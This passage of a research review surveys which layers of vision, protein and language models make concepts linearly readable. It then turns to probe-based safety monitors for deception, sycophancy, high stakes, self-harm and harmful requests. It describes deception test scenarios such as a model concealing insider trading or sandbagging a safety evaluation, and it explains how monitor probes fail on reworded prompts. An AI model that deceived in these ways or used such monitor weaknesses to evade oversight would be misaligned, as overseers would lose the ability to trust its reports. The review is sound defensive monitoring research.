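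BEiT has no separate decoder, so a single network receives the visible patches together with placeholders and predicts a code, called a visual token, for each hidden patch. If the hypothesis is right, its best layer should lie before the end. Bao, Dong and colleagues reported in *BEiT* (2021) that the best layer for a linear probe on ImageNet was the ninth of 12 in the base model (75% depth) and the fourteenth of 24 in the large one (58%), as the hypothesis predicts.

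That contradicts Skean and colleagues, who report that BEiT's accuracy keeps rising towards the last layer. They may have used a version of BEiT fine-tuned on labelled images, which would probably peak later because its last layers have learned to separate classes.

*Context Autoencoder for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2022) compared BEiT and MAE with its own model, which separates the encoder from reconstruction more strictly. All three encoders were the same size and trained for 300 passes through the data.

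| Model | What does the reconstruction | What it predicts | Linear probe on the last layer | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEiT | The same network | Visual tokens | 37.6% | 83.0% |
| MAE | A separate decoder | Pixels | 61.5% | 82.9% |
| Context Autoencoder | Separate prediction modules | Visual tokens | 64.1% | 83.6% |

BEiT and the Context Autoencoder predict the same kind of token, so the target alone can't explain the difference between them. The nearly equal scores after fine-tuning suggest that BEiT learned features as useful as the others did, but that these features aren't linearly readable at its last layer.

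BEiT processes placeholders during training but receives complete images when researchers probe it, which probably also contributes to the 24-point gap between BEiT and MAE. When He and colleagues put placeholders into MAE's encoder, probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 59.6%, even though MAE kept its separate decoder. That 14-point drop is more than half the size of the gap, although it came from a larger model with longer training.

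The level of detail in the training target also matters. He and colleagues point out that a missing word carries much more meaning than a missing pixel, so BERT can use a very simple decoder. In *MOCA* (2023), an image model predicted high-level visual concepts instead of pixels, and shallow decoders worked better than deep ones. *MOCA* attributes this to the target being closer to the encoder, which makes high-level information more readily available in the encoder's output.

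This could explain why language models keep sentiment and toxicity readable up to the last layer although they have no separate decoder. The tone of a text affects which words are likely to come next, so the last layers still need that information. The colour of an individual pixel depends much less on what kind of animal a picture shows. In protein models, neighbouring amino acids and local structure may similarly help more than distant ancestry in the final choice of an amino acid, but this is conjecture.

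Two models fit the hypothesis poorly. ProtT5, a protein model, has a separate decoder, and researchers normally read only its encoder. Valeriani and colleagues found that the encoder's intrinsic dimension still rises at the end, as in ESM-2. The last layers evidently still transform the representation, though a rise in dimension doesn't prove that homology information fades. AIM, an autoregressive image model, also trains with a prediction head that engineers later discard, but its class information still peaks in the middle layers. Autoregressive training may therefore contribute to a late decline, even if it isn't necessary for one.

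### Mismatch between the training task and the tested concept

Reconstruction can't be the only cause, because abstract information also fades in models that never rebuild their input. The SimCLR method, for example, trains an image network to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture, such as different crops, and different outputs for different pictures. Engineers add a small head to the network for this training and then remove it.

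In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) studied why removing the head helps. With these methods, probing the layer just below the head instead of the head's output can raise ImageNet accuracy by about 30 percentage points. They suspected a mismatch between the training task and object recognition. The head learns to ignore whatever differs between the altered versions of an image, including some information that is useful for recognising objects.

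To test this, they kept SimCLR's training method but changed which pictures counted as a matching pair. When pairs were different pictures from the same class, the head's output then classified ImageNet pictures better than the layer below it did. When pairs were pictures that another trained model placed close together, the advantage of removing the head shrank on several tasks. The head was present in both cases, so the loss depends on how well the training task fits the test rather than on the head's presence alone.

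The best layer to probe can also differ between properties within one network. Bordes and colleagues trained a network to predict the rotation of objects in computer-generated scenes. A probe for rotation worked best at the last layer, while a probe for the spotlight's position worked best three to five layers earlier. The last layers had kept the information needed for the training task but made the spotlight's position harder to read.

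On this broader account, reconstruction is one case of mismatch. The account also covers the Perception Encoder, whose last layers build a vector for matching captions and lose detail that other tasks need. Joeres and colleagues ran the closest protein counterpart to the SimCLR experiment. Once ESM-2 had been fine-tuned on the tested property, probe scores generally rose up to the last layer. The SimCLR and ESM-2 experiments, in different kinds of model, make mismatch the best-supported explanation for the late decline.

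Mismatch doesn't explain other features of the profile, such as why Image GPT's best layer is at 40% depth instead of 80%. How a model is trained can affect the profile even when the objective stays the same. Bordes and colleagues trained the same image classifier with two optimisation recipes. Probe accuracy varied considerably across the tested layers of the well-regularised version, but was nearly flat across those of the version that had overfitted its training data.

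### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies applies one method to language, vision and protein models of matched size. Valeriani and colleagues come closest, but their main results cover only proteins and images. Their one large language model has 70 billion parameters, while their largest protein model has 3 billion. Acevedo and colleagues compare text with images, and Batra and colleagues cover vision, language and speech. A fair comparison would also need concepts of similar difficulty, since a film review's sentiment and a protein's distant ancestry may not be equally abstract.

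To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train several models on the same data with the same basic architecture. Half would predict the next piece and half would fill in hidden pieces, and some in each half would have a separate decoder. Researchers could then probe every layer for the same concepts. Image patches are a convenient starting point because both objectives already work on them.

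In a more modest experiment on proteins, researchers could train an ESM-2-style encoder with decoders of one, two, four and eight layers, as He and colleagues did for images, and measure how much information about remote homology each encoder layer holds. If that information still halves at the encoder's last layer with the deepest decoder, the need to recover amino acids at that layer can't be what removes it.

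## At what depth do safety-relevant concepts become readable in language models?

Probes for safety-relevant concepts in language models usually work best between about a quarter and two thirds of the way through the network. The table lists the layers that different studies selected, from shallowest to deepest.

| Concept | Model | Layer | Relative depth | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Llama-3.3-70B | 22 of 80 | 28% | Performance of trained linear probes |
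| Deception | Llama-3.1-8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | Earliest layer with the highest AUROC |
| Truth of simple statements | Llama-2-13B | 15 of 40 | 38% | Deepest layer at which the end of the statement affects the model's verdict |
| High stakes | Llama-3.3-70B | 31 of 80 | 39% | Highest accuracy in an early sweep |
| Safety behaviours in written reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 13–15 of 32 | 41–47% | Largest gap in average similarity to the behaviour's direction |
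| Sycophancy | Llama-3.1-8B | 19 of 32 | 59% | Earliest layer with the highest AUROC |
| Harmful actions by an AI agent | Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 61% | Highest F1 score, averaged over classes |
| High stakes | Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 32 | 63% | Earliest layer with the highest AUROC |
| Self-harm | Four models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters | Last or next to last | 96–100% | Highest AUROC |

The studies use different selection rules, which explains part of the spread in depth. The high-stakes concept appears at 39% of the depth in one study and 63% in another, although both drew on the same training data.

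### Truth

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with simple statements about cities, translations and numbers. They first used activation patching to find where the model computes whether a statement is true. One prompt ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and a second replaced Chicago with Toronto, making the claim true. They patched activations from the second prompt into the first, one token position and one layer at a time, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

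Activations had a large effect at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the final token, where the model answers. Marks and Tegmark hypothesise that the activations at the end of the statement represent the model's judgement of the whole claim. In Llama-2-13B, they read the activations at the full stop in layer 15 of 40, the deepest layer of that group.

True and false statements separate quickly in the early-middle layers, and somewhat later when a statement joins two claims with "and". The plots look much the same from the early-middle to the late-middle layers, so layer 15 is not special.

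In early layers, the direction from false to true statements about cities is roughly opposite to the corresponding direction for statements that contain "not". At layer 12 the two directions are almost at right angles, and in later layers they line up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers represent how closely a city and a country are associated. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" both contain a closely associated pair, but only the first is true. A probe trained only on statements without "not" could therefore score well at an early layer by detecting association rather than truth.

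A truth probe could also be detecting plausibility instead of truth. The log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to statements about cities correlates with their truth at 0.85, but at −0.63 when the statements contain "not". Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some test sets where plausibility and truth conflict. Truth probes transferred much better, and in the two larger models, those trained on number comparisons labelled more than 95% of Spanish translations correctly. The middle layers therefore represent something about truth that plausibility doesn't explain.

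Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, propose that language models might learn to track truth because it helps them predict text. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, whether the earlier ones are true is a clue to what comes next. Their toy transformer first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false linearly. The model has a single layer, so the experiment shows how a truth direction can arise but not at what depth.

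### Deception, sycophancy and high stakes

A statement can be false without being meant to mislead, so studying deception requires separate data. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B. The two examples in each training pair contain the same fact, but a system prompt (an instruction that precedes the conversation) describes the assistant as honest in one and deceptive in the other. They tested the probes on scenarios such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on a safety evaluation.

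Bajwa and Poesio report that the logistic-regression probe, at layer 22 of 80, had an AUROC of 0.964 on role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to lie. But performance depends heavily on the test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), one probe from the Goldowsky-Dill study scored from 0.39 to 0.94.

Bajwa and Poesio reused the design on Llama-3.1-8B and added two behaviours. For each behaviour, they tested a difference-of-means probe at all 32 layers, averaging over tokens and holding out a fifth of the pairs at a time.

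| Behaviour | Selected layer | AUROC there | What differs within a training pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 1.000 | Whether the system prompt asks for honesty or deception |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 0.940 | Whether the reply agrees with a user's false claim or gives the truth |
| High stakes | 20 | 0.949 | Whether the user's message describes a situation with serious consequences |

They attribute the order to the complexity of what each probe has to detect. The deception probe has to detect a single contrast in persona, typically from six tokens. The high-stakes probe has to assess a whole situation from a median of 58 tokens. The sycophancy probe reads short replies, but in 29% of the non-sycophantic examples the user was right and the model agreed. Agreement alone therefore isn't enough to identify sycophancy, and the probe has to combine the reply with whether the user's claim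 is true.

The explanation is plausible, but it rests on only three behaviours, and the choice of layer 12 for deception is partly a tie-break, since layers 12 and 13 both reach an AUROC of 1.000. The AUROC is at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, so deception is also almost perfectly readable at the layers selected for sycophancy and high stakes. The evidence that deception becomes readable earlier is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is best read at earlier layers.

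Deception may become readable early simply because the system prompt contains the label. The replies in each deception pair are identical, but a probe can distinguish them as soon as attention has carried the word "honest" or "deceptive" from the prompt to the reply, whether or not the model has formed any intention to deceive.

The tests on new data fit this concern. Four of the five probes scored above 0.95 on a set where the replies are again identical and only the background in the system prompt makes them honest or deceptive. The best probe scored only 0.706 on the role-playing scenarios, where the reply itself is either honest or a lie. Bajwa and Poesio ran these tests only at layer 12, so probes at a later layer might score higher.

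The high-stakes data came from *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025), which defines an interaction as high-stakes if the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, as with medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 training messages in four languages. The team chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B for the probe, based on cross-validated accuracy on these messages. In a later sweep, layer 30 was slightly more accurate, and accuracy fell slowly in deeper layers.

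The best type of probe learns how much weight to give each token. Its AUROC averaged 0.916 on six datasets from other sources, compared with 0.929 for the same 70-billion-parameter model when asked to classify the conversations. At a threshold that raised a false alarm on 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, while the best language-model classifier caught 55%. The probe needs about a millionth of the computation because it reuses activations the monitored model has already produced.

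Bajwa and Poesio suggest that a larger model may detect stakes earlier, which would explain why the same concept peaked at 39% of the depth in one study and 63% in the other. The studies also selected layers differently. McKenzie and colleagues used the accuracy of a trained logistic probe, while Bajwa and Poesio used the AUROC of a difference of means. Bajwa and Poesio also excluded formatting tokens, which made up 53% of the tokens in a training example. The two high-stakes results are 24 percentage points of depth apart, and deception and high stakes are 25 points apart within the smaller model, so a change of model and method can evidently shift the selected layer about as much as a change of concept.

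### Do more complex concepts need deeper layers?

In *Exploring Concept Depth*, Jin, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the complexity explanation on a wider range of tasks. They trained a logistic regression at every layer of nine Gemma, Llama 2 and Qwen models for each of nine yes-or-no tasks. The table shows accuracy in percent on six of these tasks for Llama-2-13B.

| Task | First layer | 25% depth | 50% depth | Last layer |
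|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this city in this country? | 48.1 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| Is this more varied factual claim true? | 48.6 | 76.3 | 81.2 | 76.0 |
| Is this tweet hate speech? | 71.9 | 83.2 | 83.9 | 83.5 |
| Is this film review positive? | 73.2 | 94.2 | 94.5 | 94.6 |
| Is the answer to this multi-step question yes? | 56.7 | 67.6 | 76.3 | 69.3 |
| Is the coin still heads up after these flips? | 47.5 | 53.0 | 82.5 | 64.5 |

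Jin and colleagues conclude that simple concepts emerge in shallow layers and complex concepts need deeper ones. The coin task, whose answer depends on counting flips across several sentences, supports this well. The probe's accuracy is near chance a quarter of the way through the layers but clearly above chance halfway through.

The argument is partly circular, though, because they classed a task as easy if probes did well on it at an early or middle depth. They also measured difficulty independently, by asking three language models to do the tasks, but the resulting ranking matches the depth profiles only loosely. The models averaged 92% on the city statements and 76% on hate speech, yet a probe on the first layer finds nothing useful about the cities and already separates much of the hate speech. Sarcasm was the third-hardest task for the models, at 66%, but a probe a quarter of the way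 through Llama-2-7B detected it with 89% accuracy.

The way the datasets were built is a better explanation for the first-layer results. The city statements come from Marks and Tegmark, who drew the countries in false statements with the same frequencies as in true ones. A statement that ends in "China" is therefore no more likely to be true than any other, and individual words don't indicate whether a statement is true. Tweets aren't balanced this way, and some words are much more common in hateful ones.

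Accuracy can also make a concept look readable when it isn't. Jin and colleagues say that models understand one dataset of common-knowledge claims in shallow layers, because accuracy is stable from the start. In Llama-2-13B, it is 74% at the first layer and 76% halfway through. But the F1 score, which ignores correct rejections, rises from 0.03 to 0.52 over the same layers, so the first-layer probe must have been giving the more common answer almost every time. The AUROC, which rises from 0.62 to 0.75, is a fairer measure of how the concept develops.

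Jin and colleagues found that accuracy in Gemma-2B levelled off at a later layer when they stored the weights with 8 bits instead of 16 or 32, or put random characters before the question. Bajwa and Poesio ran their model with 8-bit weights, which may have made the layers they selected slightly deeper.

A study of reasoning models gives less support to a link between complexity and depth. In *Annotating the Chain-of-Thought*, Chacón Menke, Tan and Kamioka (2025) labelled more than 50,000 sentences of written reasoning with 20 behaviours. Some are simple, such as rephrasing the prompt, and others seem more abstract, such as speculating about the user's motive. For all 20 behaviours, the difference-of-means direction from the middle layers best separated sentences with the behaviour from sentences without it. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, layers 13 to 15 worked best overall.

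The study measures the gap in average cosine similarity, which doesn't account for how much individual sentences vary, so it could miss differences in depth that a probe's AUROC would reveal. Because the labels describe what a sentence expresses in words, the study also doesn't establish at what depth a model represents a motive or concern that it leaves unstated.

### Harmful requests and "safety layers"

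An alternative to training a probe for each concept is to look for the layers where a chat model starts to process harmful requests differently. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small set of consecutive middle layers is crucial for distinguishing malicious requests from normal ones.

The method first compares activations for pairs of requests at each layer. In the early layers, a normal request and a malicious one are about as similar as two normal requests. From some middle layer onwards, the mixed pairs become much less similar. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (2026) explains that the method then refines this range by scaling the parameters of candidate layers and checking how the model's response changes to harmless requests that it tends to refuse by mistake. The layers that most affect these refusals mark the boundaries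 of the range.

This second step is an intervention, so it locates layers that control refusal, which need not be the first layers where harmfulness is readable. In *False Sense of Security*, probes on the first layer of three chat models separated harmful from harmless prompts with 94% to 98% accuracy. *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeated the comparison of pairs and inferred that the lower layers cannot identify malicious content, which is too strong given these probe results. As with nearest neighbours, comparing whole activations can miss a difference along one direction that a probe can find.

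Two studies from September 2026 differ on whether the signal keeps growing after the middle layers. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful behaviour in complete records of an AI agent's actions. In Qwen3-4B, the average F1 score across classes peaked at 80.9 at layer 22 of 36 and was only slightly lower, at 79.0, at the last layer.

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) instead measured how far activations extend along a direction associated with harm. For 500 harmful and harmless prompts, the average for harmful ones rose at every step from layer 8 to layer 32, while the average for harmless ones stayed close to zero. The two results are compatible because a probe's accuracy depends on the distance between the two groups relative to the spread within each. Activations usually get longer with depth as each layer adds to the residual stream, so distance and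 spread can grow together, and their ratio may stay constant or even fall.

### When a probe reads words instead of meaning

If harmful examples use different words from harmless ones, a probe can tell them apart as early as the first layer, because the activations there still largely reflect which words are present. The concept then seems to appear early, even if the model computes its meaning in much later layers.

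*False Sense of Security* tested how much probes for harmful requests depend on such cues. In the main experiments, probes applied to the last token at the last layer of seven chat models were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same datasets. A naive Bayes classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases in the prompts was 84% to 100% accurate, and usually above 95%.

The researchers then asked GPT-4o to make the harmful prompts harmless while keeping their structure, for example by turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8–37% of the altered prompts as harmless. The figure rose to 83–100% when GPT-4o also rephrased the prompts to break the original pattern. The probes had therefore learned the style of the harmful datasets as well as their vocabulary. They also wrongly flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that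 contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

To see whether depth matters, the same study trained probes on three layers and tested them on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests the probes had not seen. The table shows their accuracy in percent.

| Model | Layer | Same datasets | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | First | 94.2 | 24.0 |
| | Middle | 99.7 | 38.4 |
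| | Last | 99.6 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | First | 97.9 | 23.3 |
| | Middle | 99.6 | 31.7 |
| | Last | 99.5 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | First | 97.1 | 32.5 |
| | Middle | 99.9 | 46.0 |
| | Last | 99.6 | 43.4 |

The study emphasizes that all three depths fail in much the same way. But on unfamiliar data, the middle and last layers score 8 to 18 points higher than the first in every model, while on familiar data the gap is at most 5.5 points. This suggests that the deeper layers carry somewhat more information than vocabulary alone, although an ordinary test doesn't show most of that advantage.

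The probes may still carry some information about harm despite their low scores on AdvBench. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so accuracy there depends entirely on the cut-off. A probe could rank harmful requests above harmless ones and still fail because all its scores had shifted below the cut-off. When asked directly, the models classified more than 99% of AdvBench as harmful. The information is therefore available somewhere in the network, but the probes learn an easier rule from their training data.

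A simple check is to score a word-count classifier on the same data and draw its result as a horizontal line across the depth profile. Only performance above that line needs to be explained by the network's processing. McKenzie and colleagues found that their first synthetic messages relied too heavily on certain words, so they changed how they generated the data and removed examples that a word-count classifier found too easy. The best word-based classifier then did far worse than their probe on the outside datasets. Their result at layer 31 is therefore less open than most results on harmful requests to the objection that word choice alone explains it.

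The shortcut and the concept can become readable at different layers, which is the more serious problem for claims about depth. In the experiment with negated city statements, association dominates the early layers and truth becomes readable later. An accuracy curve for the statements without "not" would show both as a single early rise. To separate them, researchers need to test every layer on examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

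### Why does one study find self-harm at the very end?

In *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026) conclude that information about self-harm "crystallizes" at 93% to 97% of the model's depth, which is very different from what most other studies report. They trained probes to detect self-harm in social media posts, using four chat models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and two datasets of 400 and 600 posts.

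In their own results, it comes even later. The best layer was the last one in six of the eight model-dataset combinations and the next to last in the other two. The lower percentages match counting layers from 0, which makes the last of 16 layers number 15, or 94%.

The curves rise with depth on both datasets, and the best AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.82 on the harder one and between 0.92 and 0.97 on the easier one. Such a consistent result is unlikely to be due to chance, but several features of the method could favour late layers.

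The rise may come late partly because the probes read only the last token of each post. Attention has to carry information about earlier words to that position, and McKenzie and colleagues found that last-token probes did consistently poorly on high stakes. This probably doesn't account for all of the delay. In the vision-language models that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues studied, the safety verdict reached the final token at 54% to 70% of the depth.

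The treatment of scale may matter more. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros did not rescale the activations, and they trained every probe with the same penalty on large weights. Logistic regression with such a penalty minimises

prediction error + λ‖w‖²,

where w is the vector of weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If activations are ten times longer, weights a tenth as large give the same predictions, and the penalty term shrinks by a factor of 100. Since activations usually grow with depth, the penalty restricts probes in early layers much more than in late ones. A weaker penalty can also lead to overfitting on a few hundred posts, so the net effect is uncertain. Rescaling each coordinate at every layer, as Bajwa and Poesio did for their logistic regressions, would test this explanation cheaply.

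The same study contains a result that points to the middle. Besides training probes, the researchers computed the difference of means at each layer and measured the gap between the two groups along it in units of their spread, a quantity called Cohen's d. In Llama-3.2-3B, on the easier dataset, d peaked at 2.20 at layer 14 of 28, whereas the logistic probe did best at layer 27, where d was 2.08. If the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, the corresponding AUROC is

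AUROC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. That gives 0.94 at layer 14 and 0.93 at layer 27. So by this measure, self-harm is about as readable halfway through the model as near the end. The logistic probe's 0.972 at layer 27 comes from combining further directions.

Bajwa and Poesio selected their layers with a difference of means, so this is the fairer comparison with their results. It covers only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that the choice of probe explains much of the disagreement.

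The directions also change with depth. Their cosine similarity averages 0.76 to 0.92 between neighbouring layers, but only 0.14 to 0.38 between the first and last thirds of a network. A model can therefore represent self-harm at many depths but differently at each, so a probe trained at one depth may fail at another.

A late peak also doesn't guarantee that the probe detects meaning. At the best layer on the harder dataset, the probes mostly missed posts that expressed self-harm figuratively or mentioned it in news, legal or pop-culture contexts. Their false alarms were mainly posts about mental health advocacy, posts with content warnings, and descriptions of someone else's crisis. One would expect these errors from a classifier that still relies partly on crisis vocabulary. The study has no word-count baseline, so it is unclear how much of the AUROC at any layer comes from recognising a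 person in distress.

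## Which layers should a safety monitor read?

If a monitor reads only one layer, most layers from the middle of the network onwards work about as well as the best one, at least on data similar to the training data. Combining layers helps more than choosing the best single layer, particularly when false alarms must be rare. However, the choice of tokens and training examples can matter more than the choice of layers.

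### Selecting a layer step by step

Researchers typically select a layer as follows:

1. Run the model on labelled examples and store the activations at every layer, usually reduced to one vector per example.
2. Split the examples into five groups. At each layer, train a probe on four groups and score it on the fifth, then repeat until every group has served as the test. Matched pairs have to stay in the same group, or the test will contain near-copies of the training examples.
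3. Average the five scores at each layer and pick a layer.
4. Retrain the probe there on all the training examples and set a cut-off, such as one that flags 1% of harmless examples.
5. Keep the layer and the cut-off fixed, and test the probe on datasets from other sources.

Bajwa and Poesio use a difference of means in the second step because it is quick to compute, and they draw a logistic-regression curve over the result as a check. They select the layer using only training data, so the choice can't inflate the scores on their test sets.

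The fourth step needs more harmless examples than some studies have. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested probes on instructions for robots and set each 1% cut-off from only 40 to 47 harmless examples, so the cut-off was the highest score among them. In one case, it flagged six of ten harmless instructions for a task the probe had not seen.

The third step depends on what counts as the best layer. In the invented example below, each cross-validated score is uncertain by about 0.004.

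| Layer | Cross-validated AUROC | AUROC on a new kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.970 | 0.72 |
| 12 | 0.988 | 0.79 |
| 16 | 0.991 | 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.992 | 0.84 |
| 24 | 0.989 | 0.80 |

Layer 20 has the highest cross-validated score, layer 12 is the earliest layer that scores within 0.004 of that, and layer 16 does best on new data. An early layer is useful if the monitor has to act before the model finishes processing the input, but here layer 12 does worst of the three on new data. Engineers can instead choose the layer that does best on new data, but they then need another dataset to test it fairly.

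*TRACE* (2026), a method for monitoring and editing responses, picks the layer with the highest average accuracy, or the earlier layer if there is a tie. It chooses the layer using one dataset and uses a second only to check that the layer still works. In a repeat test with longer responses and new random splits, the layers chosen for two models stayed within 0.25 percentage points of the best layer.

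The highest-scoring layer can also be useless. When *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* set no minimum depth, four of five rounds of its search on one robot-control model selected the token vectors that enter the first layer. The AUROC was 0.96 to 1.00, but a word-count classifier did equally well. A minimum depth would exclude those vectors, but a deeper probe could still rely on the same words, so the word-count comparison would still be necessary.

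The best layer may also depend on how the probe pools tokens, since information can take several layers to reach the last token. Engineers who change the pooling method should therefore search for the best layer again.

### Middle layers compared with the last layer

Several defensive studies find that harmfulness is easier to detect from the middle layers than from the last one. In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B. The average F1 score across seven safety datasets peaked at about 79 in the middle layers and was lower in the last layer.

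Choosing a layer on validation data can give only a small advantage over using the last layer. *Geometry-Lite* (Sim and Park, 2026) compared probes on nine chat models with 1.2 to 70 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.933 at the last layer and 0.941 at the layer that did best on validation data. On the three benchmarks it had designated as hard, the averages were 0.859 and 0.868. For Llama-3.1-8B, the last layer did better than the selected one on these benchmarks (0.888 against 0.875).

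*ForeSight* (2026) reports a similar reversal in Llama-3.1-8B, with an average F1 score of 59.9 for the "best" single layer and 60.9 for the last. The "best" layer can only score lower if it was selected on different data, so the choice probably did not transfer here either.

The exact layer mattered even less in *$D^2$-Monitor* (2026), which studied LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model that refines many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. Across two versions of the monitor, F1 scores at layers 20, 24, 28 and 32 ranged from 89.1 to 89.7 in a single run. A middle layer is a sensible default, and searching every layer for the best one is unlikely to improve a monitor much.

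### Would the feed-forward output be easier to read?

Most probes read the residual stream after a complete layer. In a post that the forum LessWrong automatically rejected, Cappelli proposes reading the output of the layer's feed-forward network (MLP) before it joins the stream. Cappelli argues that the stream mixes the layer's new result with everything earlier layers added.

Cappelli measured separation as one minus the cosine similarity between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. At layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini, the separation was 0.39 for the feed-forward output and 0.06 for the residual stream. In five other models, the separation was 2.0 to 3.9 times as large for the feed-forward output as for the residual stream.

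This measure doesn't show how well a probe would work, because the measure also depends on what the two classes have in common. Suppose the class averages are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their separation is only 0.02. If the shared first coordinate shrinks from 10 to 1, the separation rises to 1, although the averages are still 2 units apart. A linear probe can ignore the shared coordinate, so it would do equally well in both cases. The residual stream may simply have a larger shared component, since it accumulates the outputs of many layers.

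The evidence is also thin. The posted code compares eight harmful prompts with eight harmless ones by default and reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the main comparison. Cappelli also has a patent pending. A proper test would train the same kind of probe on both vectors at every layer, using thousands of prompts with similar vocabulary. It would then compare detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate on datasets not used in training.

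### Monitors that combine layers

Combining layers could help because probes at different layers make partly different errors, which can cancel out, and because different layers may represent different aspects of harm.

SIREN, the monitor that Jiao and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in 2026, first averages the activations over tokens at each layer. It then trains a linear probe there with a penalty that pushes most weights towards zero, and keeps the coordinates with the largest weights. If f_ℓ is the F1 score of layer ℓ's probe on validation data, the layer receives the weight

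α_ℓ = (f_ℓ − f_min)/(f_max − f_min),

where f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest scores of any layer. Three layers with scores of 70, 76 and 79 would have weights of 0, 0.67 and 1. A small nonlinear network then classifies the weighted coordinates from all layers together.

The table compares SIREN with guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe. Each guard model has the same base model as the SIREN version next to it. The scores are average F1 over seven datasets.

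| Base model | SIREN | Guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 85.6 | 81.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 85.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 86.7 | 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.3 | 77.0 |

SIREN was trained on the training splits of these same seven datasets, which probably gave it an advantage over guard models built around their own safety policies. A fairer test used harmful reasoning traces from a dataset that SIREN had not been trained on. In that test, the SIREN versions built on the largest models still beat the guard models by an average of 11.2 points.

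SIREN scores about 8 points higher than the best single-layer probe, but combining layers may not account for all of that gain. The single-layer probes are linear while SIREN's final classifier is not, so a nonlinear probe on one layer would be a useful comparison. The weighting formula adds little, since treating all layers equally lowered the average by only 1.3 points in the two smallest models.

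*ForeSight* found a larger gain in Llama-3.1-8B, where combining selected signals from several layers raised the average F1 score from 59.9 to 73.1.

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, let the monitor learn which tokens and layers to use. Their simplest learned version gives each token vector x_i a score and a weight,

s_i = tanh(w·x_i),  α_i = exp(s_i)/Σ_j exp(s_j),

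and adds up the weighted vectors to get one summary per layer. It then combines the layer summaries in the same way. A larger version uses an attention mechanism with 35 million parameters for both steps.

On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, simple pooling over tokens and layers of Llama-3.2-3B gave an F1 score of 73.5. The learned weights raised it to 80.5, and the attention version reached 84.5. A separate classifier scored 82.2, and a method that uses only the model's scores for its first output token scored 77.8. On WildGuardMix, a larger dataset that includes adversarial prompts, the attention version scored 88.6, close to the 88.9 of a guard model with 7 billion parameters.

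Performance was much worse on unfamiliar data. When Meyoyan and Del Corro trained the attention version on WildGuardMix and tested it on ToxicChat, it scored 72.9, though the 7-billion-parameter guard model did slightly worse, at 70.8. Their main comparisons don't include a single-layer version of the same monitor, so they don't separate the benefit of choosing layers from the benefit of choosing tokens.

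They also report that no single layer dominates the learned weights. For toxic prompts, the weight is spread over layers 17 to 28 of 28. But the formula always spreads the weight somewhat, because tanh stays between −1 and 1. With 29 layer summaries (28 layers plus the input), no layer can receive more than e/(e + 28/e), or 21%, of the weight. The weights therefore don't show that a single layer would be insufficient.

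### Strict cut-offs and unfamiliar benchmarks

Sim and Park's comparison better isolates the effect of combining layers, because one of their monitors uses logistic regression at every layer, just as their single-layer probe does at one. The monitor then feeds the scores from all layers into a second logistic regression. Another monitor combines difference-of-means scores in the same way.

Their own method, Geometry-Lite, describes how each prompt moves through the network relative to the boundary between safe and unsafe. At each layer, it measures the position of the last token in three ways, of which the simplest is

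m_ℓ = ‖h_ℓ − μ_unsafe‖ − ‖h_ℓ − μ_safe‖,

where each μ is the average activation of a class at that layer. A positive value means that the prompt is closer to the safe average. The other two measures use nearest neighbours and a logistic regression. Thirteen numbers summarise each of the three curves, and a final logistic regression classifies the resulting 39 numbers.

| Monitor | AUROC, familiar benchmarks | Caught at 1% false alarms | Caught at 5% false alarms | AUROC, unfamiliar benchmark |
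|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer, logistic regression | 0.941 | 34.1% | 68.6% | 0.842 |
| All layers, logistic regression | 0.954 | 38.5% | 74.7% | 0.889 |
| All layers, difference of means | 0.911 | 28.0% | 57.4% | 0.889 |
| All layers, 39-number summary | 0.955 | 40.9% | 75.0% | 0.898 |

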